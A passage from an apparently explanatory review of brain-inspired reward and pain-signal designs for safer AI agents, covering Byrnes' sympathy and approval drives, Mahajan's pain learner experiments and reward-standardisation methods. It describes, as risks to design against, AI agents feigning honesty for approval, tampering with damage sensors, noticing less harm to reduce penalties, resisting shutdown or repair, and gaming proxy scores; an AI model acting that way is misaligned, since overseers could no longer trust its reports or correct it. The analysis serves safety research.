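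A further difficulty is getting innate drives to respond to learned ideas. The cortex learns the concept "my friend thinks I'm funny" as an unlabelled pattern of activity, yet that pattern somehow triggers an innate reaction. A programmer who wanted an AI to care about human distress would likewise have to find "human distress" among millions of unlabelled patterns. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network's internal activity represents, and ordinary classifiers that detect human faces and voices.

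In 2024 Byrnes sketched a brain circuit that might solve this problem in people, and in 2025 he described two drives it could produce. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they feel bad. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant when others feel good about us, which he thinks leads to pride, following social norms and seeking status.

In his 2026 work, Byrnes considers what a powerful AI would do with these drives. With sympathy reward alone, it might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because that would maximise pleasure. Approval reward could restrain it by making it proud of respecting people's wishes. But an AI can also earn approval by *seeming* honest, and Byrnes expects that to be easier to learn than honesty. Its sympathy might also extend too narrowly or too broadly, so that it ignores human suffering or spends resources on the welfare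 of teddy bears.

The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes doubts that anyone will completely reverse-engineer the real one. Even a perfect copy might behave differently in a machine. Human drives develop in a human body, among people of roughly similar strength who can catch and punish cheats. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little to fear from them. Byrnes argues that pride can keep people honest even when nobody could find out, but he thinks such motives would survive in an AI only if its designers set them up correctly. His favourite plan is to build an AI that enjoys working out the truth and sharing it. He expects this plan to fail, but the alternatives look worse to him.

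Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, also favour selective copying. Copying the whole brain would reproduce human bias and aggression along with cooperation, so they would isolate useful properties such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. They review a proposal to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, comparisons between species, and artificial networks trained on the same tasks. They call many proposals in this area embryonic.

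Selective copying only works if researchers know which properties matter. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that this is very hard to predict, and that a model of the brain's general strategy may leave out the details that make it robust. Engineers who choose wrongly can import human vices or leave out whatever kept those vices in check.

### Should an artificial agent have a pain signal?

Pain reports damage, teaches an agent what to avoid, and interrupts whatever it is doing. An engineer can separate these functions, and an agent might need any of them without the others. In people, nociception can occur without the feeling of pain, so the brain is no reason to combine the three functions.

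An agent can report damage without using a reward. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes a robot that learns what its sensors should register during a familiar movement, such as picking up an object and putting it down. A large gap between the expected and actual readings indicates a fault. The robot corrects small faults as it moves, and it can stop and ask for help with serious ones. So far the method covers only stereotyped movements learned from demonstrations.

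A good argument for keeping such an alarm out of the reward is that an agent that loses reward whenever the alarm sounds has a reason to avoid situations that would reveal a fault, or to interfere with the sensor. Mahajan's model of injury in animals suggests a related danger. Probing an injury hurts but shows how far it has healed. In the model, an animal that avoids this information can remain in pain after the injury has gone.

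For teaching, the case for a separate signal is that some losses are irreversible. A single total lets a later reward compensate for earlier damage, but a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft will not be collecting later rewards. Mahajan therefore adds a second learner to an ordinary one. The ordinary learner estimates a value Q for each action, using all rewards and punishments. The second learner uses punishments alone and estimates P, how much pain to expect in the current situation. The agent then scores its actions as follows:

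withdrawing: (1 − ω)Q + ωP

any other action: (1 − ω)Q

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the pain learner's influence. Suppose a robot at a doorway values entering at 0.6 and withdrawing at 0.2, and P is 0.5. With ω at 0.1, entering scores 0.54 and withdrawing 0.23, so the robot is likely to enter. With ω at 0.5, the scores are 0.30 and 0.35, so it is more likely to withdraw. Q already includes the danger, so the robot counts it twice, which makes it more cautious than an agent that only maximises reward.

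### The trade-off between safety and efficiency

Mahajan tested the design in simulated mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and a punishment of 0.1 on painful squares. He measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by the number of steps. Of three fixed weights, 0.5 was the safest, but with it the agent took more steps than an agent without a pain learner. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures because it was so reluctant to cross painful squares that it struggled to reach the goal.

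Caution can also stop an agent from discovering larger rewards. In one maze, a reward of 0.1 lay on the left, and a reward of 1 lay on the right behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent with no pain learner chose the two sides about equally often. As the weight on pain increased, the agent visited the right side less and learned less about the larger reward.

Mahajan's solution is to make ω track a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, so the agent becomes less cautious as its surroundings become more predictable. In the first maze, this was almost as safe as a fixed weight of 0.5 and took fewer steps. The weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went in a random direction, which kept causing prediction errors.

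Mahajan searched for suitable settings separately in each maze, so the results show that a good setting exists but not that an agent could find it. He also trained the withdrawal responses beforehand in the same maze, as a stand-in for evolution, and the pain totals appear to leave that training out. The average starts at zero, so the pain learner has no influence until something has already surprised the agent, which is poor protection if the first mistake is fatal. Because the average ignores whether an error was positive or negative, an unexpected reward also makes the agent more fearful.

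To look for a similar mechanism in people, he asked 28 volunteers in virtual reality to touch jellyfish or withdraw from them. Many wrong choices led to an electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment but mattered in the second. If people's caution changes as it does in the model, their instinct to withdraw should have weakened once they had some control.

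Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect. Mahajan compared four mathematical models of the behaviour, and the one with a changing weight fitted best. This is modest support, partly because uncertainty fell throughout the experiment, so practice or boredom might have produced the same trend. He does not claim that a separate pain system is necessary, and suggests that an ordinary learner might behave much the same way if it gave punishments more weight.

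Engineers who want early caution could therefore start by increasing the penalty for damage. The separate learner is worth adding if they need to adjust caution without retraining the agent, or to keep a memory of danger that later rewards cannot cancel.

Whether an artificial pain signal could hurt is a separate question. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be conscious whatever its designers intend. If he is right, designers have a moral reason to prefer a warning signal that works without resembling suffering, although nobody knows how to check whether they have succeeded.

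### Should harm to others use the same signal?

An agent that already avoids damage to itself might learn to avoid hurting people if harm to them were added as an input to its damage signal. This design is based on the idea that evolution built social pain on top of physical pain.

Brain evidence provides little support for completely merging concern for others with physical pain, since people's own pain and the sight of other people's injuries produced different activity patterns. At most, they may share some later stage, such as the common pattern for unpleasantness.

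A merged signal would also make an agent behave badly. Suppose a kitchen robot is about to drop a pan of hot oil. It can catch the pan and damage its own gripper, for a penalty of 3, or let the pan fall and splash a person, for a penalty of 2. If both penalties enter one pain signal, the robot lets the pan fall. The designer could multiply the penalty for harming people by 100, but that weight would then have to be right in every situation.

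Harm to the robot and harm to other people also call for different responses. Withdrawing protects a robot's gripper from a hot stove, but it may be the worst thing the robot can do after knocking someone over. In Mahajan's design, expected pain adds directly to the score for withdrawing, so including other people's injuries in expected pain would make the robot more likely to leave the scene.

Sharing someone's pain also creates a motive to look away. Byrnes suggests that people decide, without quite noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. An agent penalised only for the harm it noticed could reduce the penalty by noticing less. Someone other than the agent should therefore measure the harm, for example with a monitor that the agent cannot switch off.

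A strong signal for the agent's own damage can also give it a reason to resist shutdown or repair, if it learns to treat them as damage. With separate signals for damage to itself and harm to people, designers can keep self-protection weak while making the limit on harm to people strict.

### How shared and separate channels fail

Any score is a stand-in for what the designer wants. *Proxy failure* happens when an agent raises the score without achieving the designer's goal. Liu and colleagues' smallest mathematics model showed a mild form of this. With either training method, it met the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score fell.

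The damage from a faulty score depends on how the channels are arranged. Suppose a model gives 16 answers, eight of them correct. A second score, for style, is normally 0, but a bug sets it to 1,000 for one of the wrong answers.

| Advantage | Wrong answer with the bug | Correct answers | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, then standardise (GRPO) | 3.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Standardise each score, then add (GDPO) | 2.78 | 0.72 | −1.22 |

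When the model adds the raw scores, the bug dominates the total. The advantages of correct and wrong answers then differ by only about 0.004, so the model learns almost nothing about correctness from this question. Standardising each score separately limits the damage, because no score can contribute more than 3.75 in a group of 16, however large the error. The model still learns most strongly from the faulty answer, but it also keeps learning to be correct.

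Both methods then send the result through the whole network, so the bug also changes parts that have nothing to do with style. Separate networks limit this damage because only the style network would learn from the faulty score. The modular agents with one network for each need have this advantage, although their designers tested them on changing needs, not on faulty rewards.

An agent with separate networks still has to combine their outputs when it acts, and the fault can return at that point. If the agent simply adds the networks' values, an inflated value for style can outweigh a warning from a safety network. Giving the safety network a veto prevents this, but vetoes can also block good actions, which is another form of the trade-off between safety and efficiency. If five networks each have a veto and each wrongly blocks 5% of good actions, independently of the others, together they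 block about 23%.

Building an agent from several different decision systems may make it more robust, because a trick that works on one system may not work on the others. Suppose three systems each wrongly approve 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent and all three must approve an action, only 0.1% of bad actions get through. Animals seem to have such a mixture. Mahajan describes layers of control ranging from spinal reflexes and innate reactions to learned withdrawal and deliberate planning.

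The 0.1% figure assumes that the three systems make mistakes independently, but systems that learned from the same data may share blind spots. If all three make the same mistakes, 10% of bad actions still get through. Even if their mistakes are independent, training can select for the bad actions they miss. An agent that tries 10,000 different bad actions will find about ten that pass all three checks, and if those earn a high reward, it will learn to repeat them.

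A mixture of systems also doesn't guarantee that the best-informed one controls behavior. In experiments from the 1960s, pigeons kept pecking a lit key that they associated with food, even though each peck cancelled the food. Their learning about actions should have stopped them, but an automatic tendency to peck at signs of food overrode it. Having several systems protects an agent only if the designer also finds a good rule for choosing which one to follow, and the brain's own rule can fail.

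### The main design choices

The table compares the evidence for each choice. The engineering results come from particular models and mazes, which is a reason to test a design in a new agent before relying on it.

| Design choice | Evidence from brains | Evidence from engineering | What remains analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everything on one total | Many dopamine neurons respond to several rewards | It is simple and widely used, but it can hide which goal the agent met | That the brain trains all its systems with one number |
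| Standardise each score before adding | People judge rewards relative to the alternatives | Liu and colleagues usually found better accuracy and shorter answers than with GRPO | That the brain rescales rewards in this way |
| Reward one goal only when the agent meets another | Some dopamine responses depend on what the animal is doing | Accuracy on AIME rose when length counted only for correct answers | Any link between the two |
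| Keep a separate value for danger | Some dopamine signals respond to threats; the human test of a changing weight gave modest support | Mahajan found safer learning in small mazes, with settings chosen for each one | Calling the value "fear" or "pain" |
| Keep a damage alarm outside the reward | Nociception can occur without pain | A robot detected faults in movements it had learned | That the robot is "injured" in the animal sense |
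| Treat harm to others as the agent's own pain | Mostly against a full merger, since the activity patterns differ | Only worked examples, which count against it | That empathy is pain by another route |
| Copy sympathy and the wish for approval | The drives exist, but their circuits are uncertain | Proposals without a working system | That human drives would produce human restraint in a machine |
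| Use several decision systems with vetoes | Reflexes, learned withdrawal and planning coexist, and sometimes conflict | Independent checks reduce errors in principle, but false alarms add up | That the brain's variety evolved to prevent proxy failure |
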